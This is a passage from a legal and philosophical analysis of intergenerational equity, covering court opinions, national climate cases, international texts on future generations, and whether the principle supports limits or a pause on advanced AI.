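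Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, proposed a demanding version of the test before the Court ruled. She starts from the rule in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not let its territory be used to injure others. She argues that later generations can be among those "others" because international law already recognises their interests. On her reading, a government must analyse how a decision would affect them, arrange for somebody to represent their interests where appropriate, and adopt a policy that reflects its findings.

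Due regard would therefore differ from due diligence. A government satisfies due diligence by making its best efforts to prevent harm, while due regard may also require its final decision to be acceptable. Foster suggests that, at a minimum, a state may not impose "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on later generations. She takes the wording from cases such as a 2009 dispute over navigation on the San Juan River, in which the Court held that Nicaragua's regulations must not have a manifestly excessive effect on Costa Rica's right of passage.

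The procedural half of this reading fits paragraph 157 well, since a government can hardly give due regard to interests it has not examined. The minimum standard is more speculative. Foster acknowledges that the cases she relies on did not apply the no-harm rule, and the states protected in them already existed and could argue their own case. In a working paper on the opinion, also called *Due Regard for Future Generations*, she says the Court underplayed the subject but left room for a later court to go further.

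### The missed opportunity

Peter Lawrence, a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania, argues in a blog post about the opinion that the Court avoided deciding whether states owe future generations anything. The General Assembly had expressly asked about obligations towards present and future generations, and about the legal consequences for people in both. Only the Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, answered directly, concluding that states owe their climate obligations to future generations too. Lawrence thinks she did not explain the legal basis for this.

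Lawrence also fears that due regard will become a "box ticking" exercise, in which a government records that it considered future generations and then carries on as before. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, complains that the Court ignored decades of scholarship on what the principle requires, including Brown Weiss's list of duties.

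A defender of the Court could reply that cutting emissions now benefits later generations whether or not states owe them the cuts. Lawrence accepts this up to a point, but how a government spreads the cuts over time also matters. It could promise net zero by 2050 and leave nearly all the cuts to the 2040s, when today's children would have to pay for them.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed that problem in its own climate opinion, published earlier in July 2025. It said that climate strategies must not place "disproportionate burdens" on future generations, and that states must therefore take immediate and intermediate measures on the way to carbon neutrality. It also described humanity as a moral and legal community that endures over time, and identified an "emerging trend" towards recognising future generations as holders of rights.

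On this subject, the Inter-American opinion is clearly more useful to a campaigner than the International Court's, but its authority is narrower. It interprets mainly the human rights law of the Americas, and the United States has never ratified the region's main human rights treaty. The trend it described also rests partly on the Maastricht Principles of 2023, which experts, not states, adopted. Lawrence adds that the Inter-American Court left unclear whether anyone could bring a claim before it on behalf of future generations.

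Lawrence suggests that the International Court could at least accept written arguments from organisations speaking for future generations. The European Court of Human Rights made a comparable concession in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), when an association of older Swiss women challenged their government's climate policy. The court relaxed its rules on who may sue, partly because future generations cannot take part in decisions that will affect them.

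### Two national cases

National courts have gone further than the International Court because they often have a constitution that mentions the environment or future generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, sued on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born to have all the country's timber licences cancelled. The Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed both claims to proceed, relying on the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" and on each generation's responsibility to preserve nature for the next.

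*Oposa* is famous as a case brought partly on behalf of unborn people, but its practical result was modest. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without cancelling any licences, and the claimants did not pursue it. The living children who sued also had rights of their own, so the court could have let the case proceed without deciding anything about the unborn.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did more to protect the future, without giving the unborn any rights. In *Neubauer* (2021), the activist Luisa Neubauer and other mostly young complainants challenged a law that required Germany to cut its emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not set out later cuts in enough detail. The judges relied on an expert estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The law would have let the country use up most of that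 by 2030, forcing later governments to impose drastic restrictions on almost every part of life.

The court held that this threatened the complainants' own future freedom, and ordered parliament to set out how emissions would be reduced after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The German constitution also obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but the judges said that people not yet born do not yet hold fundamental rights.

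Lawyers can confuse children with people who do not yet exist, because both appear in the same lawsuits. Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that imprecise definitions of "future generations" have hampered both claimants and judges. A ten-year-old can ask a court to protect her life in 2090 under ordinary human rights law, but protecting someone who will be born that year requires a new kind of claim.

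Sulyok's *Transforming the Rule of Law* compares such lawsuits across jurisdictions and finds that courts are increasingly willing to protect future generations from arbitrary treatment. *Neubauer* fits that pattern because the judges objected to a law that shifted a burden into the future without a plan, though they did not set the targets themselves.

### Whether people who do not exist can have rights

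Critics of rights for future generations argue that a right protects somebody's interests, and that a person who does not exist has no interests to protect. Collins quotes the economist Wilfred Beckerman and the philosopher Joanna Pasek, who accept that future people will have interests once they are alive but deny that they have any now.

Brown Weiss replies that the rights belong to generations as groups, so nobody has to know who the members will be. A court could judge whether a generation's rights were respected by looking at the state of the soil and water and the variety of species. This answers the objection that future people can't be identified, but a future generation, like its members, does not exist yet.

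Global Policy's *Last Opportunities* better explains how we can owe duties to people who do not yet exist. Its author still feels bound by promises to a father who died more than 50 years ago, which suggests that a duty can outlast the person it is owed to. The same reasoning can apply to people not yet born. If somebody buries a bomb with a 150-year timer under a school, the children it kills will have a right to life when it explodes, and the time to respect that right is before the bomb is buried.

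For lawyers the objection is less serious than it sounds, because legislators can create rights where none existed. They did so for companies, which have no feelings or interests apart from those of people. Collins cites the political scientist Jörg Tremmel, who says that future individuals would have legal rights as soon as a lawmaker wrote those rights into law. Choosing a guardian for them is harder, because nobody can ask the unborn whether the guardian is doing a good job.

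### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a deeper difficulty. It has four steps:

1. An act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. A major policy changes when people meet and when they conceive children, so over time it changes who is born.
3. People born long after a harmful policy would mostly not have existed without it.
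4. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not left them worse off, so it has not harmed them.

Collins repeats an example from the philosopher Axel Gosseries. A teenage activist asks her father why he drove to work when he could have cycled. He replies that if he had cycled, he would have come home at a different time and conceived a different child. She would then never have existed, so he asks how his driving could have harmed her.

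Most replies to the non-identity problem reject the idea that a wrong must leave a particular person worse off. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argues that people owe the duty to whichever generation comes into existence. Another approach measures harm against a threshold. If everybody is entitled to clean water, a policy that leaves people without clean water wrongs them, even if they would not exist without the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that philosophers disagree about where to set the threshold.

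Gosseries prefers to separate justice from harm. On his view, the father may have taken more than his generation's fair share of the atmosphere even if he did not harm his daughter. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, because people often think of climate justice as compensation for harm.

In law, the problem matters more for compensation than for prevention. Reparation is usually measured against the situation that would probably have existed without the breach. A claimant born in 2150 because of the breach would not exist in that situation. A court can enforce a duty to keep an aquifer clean without this comparison, by ordering the polluter to stop. The problem also hardly affects people who are already alive, which is another reason lawyers prefer to sue on behalf of children.

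### Humphreys and injustice now

Stephen Humphreys, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, makes a political objection in *Against future generations*. He argues that the phrase "future generations" blurs important boundaries and lets people avoid urgent responsibilities to those alive today while claiming to accept responsibility for an abstract future. For example, a rich government could promise to protect the climate for everyone's grandchildren and still refuse money to a country that is flooding now.

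Jones (2025) adds in *No Future for Future Generations* that the concept of future generations in environmental law includes only some people and no other species.

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023) reply in *In Defence of Future Generations* that Humphreys overlooks much of the tradition, including Indigenous law and the work of environmental courts. They think the idea can help people seek justice across borders and generations. Lawrence also replied, and Humphreys (2023) answered both replies in *Taking future generations seriously*.

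The climate case is some evidence for the defenders. Vanuatu, a poor island state already losing land to the sea, asked the Court to recognise the rights of future generations, and evidently did not think this would weaken its claims for people alive now. Brown Weiss's theory also covers the living poor, because conserving access obliges richer people to help those who cannot use their share of the planet's resources. She accepts that people who cannot meet their own basic needs cannot be expected to provide for the future.

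But the theory assumes that the planet can support both groups, and Collins points out that this may sometimes be false. Spraying the insecticide DDT against malaria saves lives now and may damage health and wildlife later. Intergenerational equity requires a health minister to consider both effects but doesn't determine which should prevail. Humphreys's warning is most useful in cases like this, where a government could cite the interests of future people, who cannot speak for themselves, to overrule people alive today.

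### What the principle can do in a dispute today

Suppose a state plans to bury radioactive waste near a border, in containers that will last about 300 years, and a neighbouring state objects. The neighbour's claim would rest on the customary duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. Intergenerational equity would strengthen its argument that the duty covers a leak in the 24th century as well as one next year.

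If the planners had studied only the first 50 years, the neighbour could argue that they had not given due regard to later generations. A court might order a new assessment. If a treaty between the two states required "appropriate" safety measures, the court could also use the principle to choose the reading that took distant harm into account.

The principle could not create a duty by itself, and the neighbour would have no case if no treaty or customary rule covered the activity. The principle also could not override clear words, so a treaty that expressly allowed 300-year containers would still allow them. The court could not use it to decide how much today's taxpayers must spend to protect people in the 24th century unless judges adopted something like Foster's minimum standard, and even that would rule out only extreme decisions.

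Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, so nobody could bring the case there on behalf of people not yet born. In a national court, the best claimant would usually be a child living near the site, relying on a constitution that protects health or the environment.

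## Future generations in international texts on technology

Courts use intergenerational equity mainly to interpret other rules, so its effect on AI depends partly on what states have already agreed about technology. Since 1979, states have mentioned future generations in texts on space, genetics and AI, and UN officials and human rights experts have added others. The only treaty among the main texts concerns the Moon.

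References to future generations in these texts fall into four kinds:

- An aim or preamble phrase names later generations among the people a text should benefit, but requires nothing in particular.
- A duty to assess asks somebody to study long-term effects. Clauses that call for "due regard" belong here, because a government can hardly have regard to effects it has not examined.
- A limit on irreversible acts forbids certain steps, or attaches conditions to them, because later generations could not undo them.
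- A right gives later generations a claim of their own, which somebody alive today might enforce for them.

| Text | Adopted by | Addressed to | Binding? | Main use of future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement (1979) | UN General Assembly | States that join | Yes | Duty of due regard |
| Declaration on future generations (1997) | UNESCO members | Governments, organisations and individuals | No | Duty to assess; limits |
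| Declaration on bioethics (2005) | UNESCO members | States, with guidance for others | No | Duty of due regard |
| Recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | UNESCO members | States, with guidance for developers and users | No | Aim |
| Principles for the UN's own use of AI (2022) | Heads of UN bodies | UN bodies | Internal policy | Duty to assess |
| Maastricht Principles (February 2023) | Human rights experts | States, companies and international organisations | No | Right; duty to assess; limits |
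| Common Principles on Future Generations (May 2023) | Heads of UN bodies | UN bodies | Internal policy | Right; duty to assess |
| Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | UN members | Governments and the UN | No | Aim; promise to promote assessments |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN members | Governments, with requests to companies | No | None in its principles |

### The Moon Agreement

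Article 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) contains the only treaty duty in the table: "Due regard shall be paid to the interests of present and future generations". The word "shall" makes this a legal obligation for the parties. But the same sentence requires due regard to higher living standards and economic progress, which a country could cite to justify using up the most accessible ice near the Moon's south pole.

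Other articles of the Moon Agreement do not mention future generations but would do more for them. Parties must take measures to prevent disruption of the Moon's environment. They may let companies operate there only under a government's authority and continuing supervision. They must also open their stations and vehicles to other parties that give reasonable notice. No treaty in force places comparable duties on the states that host frontier AI developers.

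The Moon Agreement came into force on 11 July 1984, after Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay had ratified it, according to the United Nations' registration record. None of the five had landed anything on the Moon. In 2010 the Peace Palace Library in The Hague noted that neither the United States nor Russia had ratified it, and concluded that the agreement had no direct relevance to current space activities.

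Fukushima (2026) argues that the major space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement because some of its provisions did not fully reflect their national interests. The best-known obstacle is Article 11, which makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits parties to an international regime for sharing the benefits. Castel and Castel proposed the same status for superintelligence. The agreement's reference to future generations placed little burden on governments by comparison, and there is no sign that it kept any state out.

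### UNESCO's declarations of 1997 and 2005

On 12 November 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. The declaration is not binding and set up no body to judge compliance, but it comes closer than any of the other texts here to addressing extinction. It states that present generations should strive to ensure that humankind continues, and that they should consider how a major project might affect later generations before carrying it out. It also states that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species.

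Read literally, the last clause covers an AI project that might kill everyone. But it appears in an article on the human genome and biodiversity, so its drafters were probably thinking about biology. A government could still quote it as a soft-law basis for objecting to a dangerous training run.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* by acclamation in 2005. It is addressed to states but also offers guidance to individuals and companies. Under Article 16, the impact of the life sciences on future generations, "including on their genetic constitution", should be given due regard. The Moon Agreement has similar wording, but with "shall" instead of "should". Article 20 calls for appropriate risk assessment but sets no time horizon for it.

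Genetics is a good test of such wording because a change to an embryo's genes can pass to all of that person's descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The declaration gave nobody the power to stop or punish him, but a Chinese court imprisoned him the next year under domestic law for practising medicine illegally.

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine mentions future generations only in its preamble, but Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. About 30 states have accepted that ban. It protects later generations better than general references to future generations do, because a doctor or judge can tell whether somebody has broken it. An equivalent rule for AI would name a forbidden act, as the draft treaties with compute limits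 are meant to do.

### UNESCO's recommendation on AI

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, lists among its objectives "to safeguard the interests of present and future generations". States apply it "on a voluntary basis". It addresses states both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and gives ethical guidance to everyone else involved in an AI system, from researchers to investors. The United States, which was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

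The recommendation does not turn that objective into a specific duty towards later generations. Under it, states should introduce impact assessments that cover human rights, labour rights, the environment, and ethical and social effects, but a government could carry out all of these without looking beyond the next few years.

One clause comes close to a limit on irreversible acts. Where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply". But the clause governs who decides, and it concerns decisions that people make with the help of AI. Executives who chose to train a system they might be unable to switch off would satisfy it, because humans had made the choice.

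### Rules the UN has written for itself

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cover the UN's own use of AI. UNESCO and the UN's technology office developed them from the 2021 recommendation, and the board, which consists of the heads of the UN's agencies and programmes, endorsed them in September 2022. Under the sustainability principle, UN bodies should keep assessing the effects of the AI they use, including effects on future generations, and act against harmful ones. The duty to assess is real, but the UN mostly uses AI for tasks such as translation and data analysis and trains no frontier models.

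The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023) go further, though they too apply only inside the UN. They describe future generations as "rights holders" and state that today's decisions must reflect their interests. Under the principles, UN bodies should promote "rigorous future impact assessments" and take precautions where present actions could cause irreversible damage. The principles also forbid meeting the needs of future people at the expense of people who are poor now, which partly answers Humphreys's worry about injustice today.

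The text defines future generations as people who do not exist yet, so it excludes children. Agencies decide how to apply the principles within their own mandates. An agency could therefore assess the long-term effects of an AI project it funds, but could not require a company or a member state to do the same.

### The Maastricht Principles

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) contain the strongest wording, but the human rights experts who adopted them cannot make law. The experts adopted the principles on 3 February 2023, after almost six years of work. The signatories, who include current and former members of UN human rights bodies, intended both to clarify existing law and to develop it, and the principles do not always separate the two. The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future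 Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides about 250 pages of legal commentary.

According to the principles, future generations are already legally entitled to human rights, because no human rights treaty limits those rights to people now alive. A state violates those rights if it develops or uses AI systems that "threaten the full enjoyment of human rights of future generations". This is the only clause in these texts that expressly connects AI with the rights of people not yet born, but it is circular because it does not explain which systems pose such a threat.

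Other provisions are more useful. They require states to regulate companies whose conduct could foreseeably harm later generations, including abroad. States must also restrict, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a "reasonably foreseeable and substantial risk" to those generations' rights. Liebenberg and colleagues give genetic engineering and geo-engineering as examples, but the rule would also apply to research on superintelligence. Impact assessments must expressly cover future generations. The provisions also treat discounting harm because it will happen later as discrimination, which would rule out standard cost-benefit analysis.

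The Maastricht Principles also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and increase it with the scale and permanence of the possible harm. In the earlier example, where a state's own experts give a training run a 1% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the developer would have to justify the run with very strong evidence because nobody could reverse the outcome. That makes refusal more likely than under any of the other texts. But the principles do not define a "substantial" risk, so the developer could argue that 1% does not qualify. The International Court of Justice also declined to reverse the burden of proof in 2010, so on this point the principles describe the law their drafters wanted.

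Their definition of future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist" creates a further difficulty. Taken strictly, it means that human extinction would violate no future generation's rights, because no such generation would ever exist. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they also require strong precaution against irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life.

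### The two texts of 2024

World leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as annexes to the Pact for the Future. They did so by consensus, although Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others had proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024). All three texts are political commitments without binding force.

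The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) refers throughout to the "needs and interests" of later generations but never expressly gives them rights. Leaders pledge to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and reduce the risks through governance at all levels. They also promise to promote forward-looking impact assessments, develop stronger analyses of future risks, and prepare for "future global shocks", commitments that a government could meet by publishing a report.

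The Declaration on Future Generations mentions neither AI nor human extinction. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), a policy brief that urged states to adopt such a text, had sections on emerging technology and existential risks. Negotiators kept the subject of emerging technology but left out existential risks.

In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments recognise that technology is creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and commit themselves to human oversight of AI from before the design stage until a system is retired. They also ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments. However, the compact's introduction and thirteen guiding principles do not mention future generations. The compact also covers only non-military technology, which excludes AI in weapons.

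### Catastrophe or environmental cost

The Pact for the Future contains the clearest link between future generations and catastrophic risk. In its opening paragraphs, leaders undertake to protect the needs and interests of present and future generations, then warn of rising "catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. The passage does not name AI. Applying it to AI requires reading it together with the compact's sentence about new risks for humanity, which is reasonable because the same leaders adopted both texts on the same day.

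The 1997 declaration and the Maastricht Principles also cover threats to human survival. The Principles list weapons of mass destruction and biological threats separately from AI. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* presents the Principles as a response to several dangers to humanity's future, including the unpredictable consequences of rapid AI development.

In other texts, the long-term danger is mainly environmental. The UN's 2023 principles list three threats to the survival of future generations: climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution. UNESCO's AI recommendation uses the word "existential" to describe humanity's need for a healthy environment. The detailed duties in its environmental chapter concern carbon emissions, energy use and the extraction of raw materials.

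Some commentators read the subject the same way. In Diplomatic Courier in September 2025, the environmental policy communicator Namrata Bhandari argued that AI governance lacks a focus on intergenerational justice. Her main examples are the energy and water that AI consumes and the gap between people who can and cannot use it. These are real burdens on later generations, but reducing them would do little about loss of control, since a data centre that ran entirely on solar power could still train a catastrophically dangerous model.

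### The Stimson Center's proposals

One of the 2024 annexes covers future generations but not AI, and the other covers AI but largely omits future generations, so the two subjects still need to be connected. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) found that nobody had yet tried to do this. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, they argue that the two subjects share principles such as safety and transparency, and that both call for precaution and a long view. They fear that short-sighted decisions about AI will concentrate power in a few hands and widen inequality, but they mention existential risk in only one sentence.

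Their main proposal is a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would continuously exchange information and ideas. It would use methods that planners already know:

- Scenario planning describes several possible futures and asks how a policy would perform in each.
- Horizon scanning looks for early signs of new technical developments or gaps in regulation.
- Backcasting starts from a future that people want, or want to avoid, and works backwards to the decisions that would lead there.

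Yusuf and colleagues intend the network to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. It could fill a gap, because the panel reports only findings with broad scientific support, while the network could consider any plausible scenario. For example, it could ask what governments would need if an AI system escaped its developer's control, without first agreeing on how likely that was. It would have no power to make anyone act on its conclusions or to obtain a company's confidential test results.

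The other proposal, an Earth Stewardship Initiative, would adapt an earlier plan to turn the UN's Trusteeship Council into a council for the global commons. The Trusteeship Council supervised territories on their way to self-government and has had no work since the last one, Palau, became independent in 1994. Yusuf and colleagues would extend the new council's remit to global public goods, including AI. The council would review how the world governs these goods and illustrate the long-term results of different decisions, for the benefit of the UN and the G20.

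Giving the council this role would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council can block by not ratifying it. It is also doubtful that frontier AI is a public good. Yusuf and colleagues call AI "non-excludable", meaning that nobody who is online can be kept from using it. That is roughly true of models anyone can download, but the companies with the most capable models can and do refuse access.

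### What has happened since 2024

The compact has had more visible results than the declaration. Its commitments on AI led to the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though neither has a specific mandate to represent people not yet born.

The declaration's best-known institutional idea was a UN special envoy for future generations. Governments only took note of António Guterres's proposal to appoint one, so they neither required the appointment nor promised to pay for it. Yusuf and colleagues list an envoy's appointment among the UN's approaches, but they cite a proposal from April 2024, five months before the declaration, which doesn't show that anyone has held the post. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, after which his successor will decide on any appointment.

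Yusuf and colleagues also wrote that national and regional initiatives were gaining momentum after the declaration, but most of their examples predate it. Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, and Hungary established a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007. Hungary later reduced that office to a deputy post under its general ombudsman. The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness since December 2024, but the Commission's president announced the post a few days before the UN adopted its declaration.

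The General Assembly will formally review the compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, based on a progress report by the Secretary-General. Under the adopted text, the Assembly's president is to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, at the 81st session, which opened in September 2026. They will consult governments on how to run the review meeting. Those consultations are the next opportunity to put future generations on the compact's agenda.

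The review of the declaration will follow in the 83rd session, which starts in September 2028, four years after its adoption.

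## Does intergenerational equity support limits on advanced AI?

An argument from intergenerational equity to limits on AI would run as follows:

1. Intergenerational equity applies beyond the environment.
2. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, would destroy what each generation holds in trust.
3. Advanced AI carries a real chance of one or the other.
4. States must therefore limit it.

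Druzin and colleagues base a similar conclusion on precaution and the right to life, which protect people alive now. Intergenerational equity would add the interests of people not yet born, who may outnumber the living many times over.

The third premise depends on expert judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even if one accepts such figures, the other premises have problems. The fourth, for instance, does not follow from the first three under current law, because intergenerational equity only guides the interpretation of existing rules. It would still have to be applied to some other duty, such as the duty to prevent harm abroad.

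### Beyond the environment

The nearest thing to a precedent for applying the principle to AI is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges considered the harm a catastrophic technology could do to people born later, including genetic defects and illness. But much of that passage concerned damage to the environment, and the Court still could not decide whether using the weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

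Sulyok notes that nuclear war, pandemics and AI also threaten future generations, and that people have invoked intergenerational equity over public debt and pensions. But her examples of this are economists' studies of Portuguese debt and Japanese pension reform, not court judgments. She limits her own study to environmental claims.

National constitutions offer a little more support. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of 196 mentioned future generations in 2021, and about 32 of those impose a duty. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on quantum technology, argues that technological change calls for reconsidering how far duties between generations extend. The paper calls for the law to develop but leaves open whether anyone can enforce the rights of people who do not yet exist.

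The most awkward evidence for supporters of such limits comes from Brown Weiss, the principle's founder. In her chapter for United Nations University, she writes that the principle should limit present conduct only in cases of long-term environmental damage, so that concern for posterity does not become "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change". A company that wanted to train a larger model could reasonably cite that passage against limits on AI.

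Her test for a violation is broader than her examples, however. She asks whether an act has a significant impact over distance or time, whether anyone could reverse it at an acceptable cost, and whether a substantial number of people would think it significant. Losing control of the world to AI would meet all three conditions. Her list of likely violations also includes destroying libraries and essential scientific knowledge, so the trust already covers more than natural resources. Extending the principle to AI is a reasonable analogy, but because it would be an extension, states have better reason to write the principle into a new treaty than to assume it already binds them.

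### Extinction and the missing claimant

A trust normally has beneficiaries, but if everybody died, no later generation would exist for the trustees to have wronged. This difficulty is separate from the non-identity problem, in which a policy changes who is born, because after extinction nobody is born.

The objection that extinction would leave no future generation to be wronged applies only if extinction is sudden and complete. If people permanently lost control to AI systems, they might go on having children for centuries, and those children would inherit fewer choices than any generation before them. They would have a strong complaint, though there might be nobody to hear it. Similarly, an extinction in 2060 would kill people born between now and then, and a lawyer could argue on their behalf today.

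Philosophers disagree about what would be wrong with sudden extinction beyond the deaths themselves. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the possible answers into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On "further-loss" views, it is also bad because everything that would have come afterwards is lost. On "pro-extinctionist" views, humanity's disappearance would be an improvement.

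Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, takes a view of the first kind. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and traumatise them. She relies on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Only people who exist at some point can reject a principle, so only the harms to existing people count. If she is right, the case against sudden extinction rests entirely on the right to life, and intergenerational equity adds nothing to it.

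Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that merely possible people may have a claim to exist. That would provide a claimant even if extinction prevented future generations from existing. But it would be an uncomfortable basis for law, because a couple who decided against having children might then have to justify that decision to the children they could have had.

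In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard appeal instead to duties to past generations. They argue that many earlier people gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, and that extinction would wrong them by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. Brown Weiss also calls humanity a partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn, but in her theory duties between generations are owed only to later ones, so a duty to the dead would be a new kind of duty.

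*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) explores the idea that humanity has value in itself and that seeking to sustain it is the right response to that value. This idea does not require a claimant, and the law already has a comparable arrangement. A charitable trust can exist for a purpose, such as maintaining a museum, without any particular person being entitled to the money. In England, the Attorney General can go to court to enforce it. A trust for the continuation of humanity could work in the same way if states named somebody to enforce it.

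Brown Weiss's own theory only partly covers extinction. She doubts that even a generation that knew it was the last would have the right to destroy the planet, because humanity is one part of a larger natural system. This argument protects the Earth, so it would not rule out an extinction that left the planet in excellent condition. Her remark about genocide is more useful, because the law treats the extinction of an entire people as worse than the murder of an equal number spread over several groups, and so already recognises a loss beyond the individual deaths. The Genocide Convention requires an intention to destroy the group, which a careless AI developer would not have, but the same reasoning applies to human extinction.

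### Cures and wealth that arrive late

The principle can also count against limits on AI. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) use it to argue for wider access. They think everyone should share in the results of AI because companies train their models on knowledge that the public has produced over centuries, much as everyone may use a book once its copyright expires. They fear that shortages of energy and network capacity will lead companies to ration AI by price, but they also want energy use to stay at a level that later generations can bear. Their argument is mainly for affordable access to AI services, so it is largely compatible with the MIRI agreement, which would leave existing models running.

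Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues more directly against long delays. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%. This result concerns only the average and does not make a 97% risk acceptable.

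When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. He favors moving quickly to human-level AI, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads this as a case for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

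Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. The online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says he had planned a second analysis, about minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, but left it for future work that might never happen. His figures therefore measure what people alive today would lose from a delay, and later generations would lose much less. Suppose a 20-year pause stopped all economic growth, which would otherwise have been 2% a year. Somebody born in 2100 would be about a third poorer than without the pause, but would still be born into a world nearly three times as rich as today's.

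Under Brown Weiss's theory, that person would have no complaint, because the duty is to pass the world on in no worse condition, not to make heirs as rich as possible. Still, an ordinary trustee can be liable for failing to invest the money. Brown Weiss expects new technology to help conserve options, as when solar panels save scarce fuels. If later people badly needed advanced AI to stop a pandemic or repair the climate, a generation that had blocked it could, like the trustee, have failed them.

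### An illustrative case: a 20-year pause

The following figures are invented to show how the tests work. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that a 20-year pause would cut it to 5%. If humanity survives, people get the long lives that Bostrom assumes. A 20-year pause is similar in length to actual proposals. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last potentially for decades.

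| Test | Build now | Pause, then build | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 10% chance of losing them all | 5% chance, and states can end the pause early | Pause |
| Quality | Could repair or ruin the environment sooner | Present damage continues for 20 years | Unclear |
| Access | Cures come sooner, for those who can get them | Nobody loses what already exists | Unclear |
| Average life left for people alive now | 1,260 years | About 1,150 years | Build now |
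| Expected future people over 1,000 years | 117 billion | 123.5 billion | Pause |

Of the three duties, conserving options most clearly supports a pause, because a government can lift a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse extinction. However, the duty does not determine when a pause should end. Even a 5% chance of losing every option is terrible, so the same reasoning would favour waiting another 20 years.

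The quality test does not address human extinction, the worst outcome, because rivers and soils might recover well without people. The result of the access test depends on what counts as part of the inheritance. A 20-year pause takes away nothing that earlier generations left, but people who fall ill during it might reasonably feel that inheriting existing medical knowledge also entitled them to the next discoveries it would have produced.

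For people alive now, the pause fails because it removes risk too slowly. It cuts the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point a year on average, while about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year anyway. At that rate some 1.2 billion people would die during the pause, roughly 15% of those now alive. (If everyone instead faced the steady risk of death that a 40-year life expectancy implies, the average after a pause would drop to about 820 years.)

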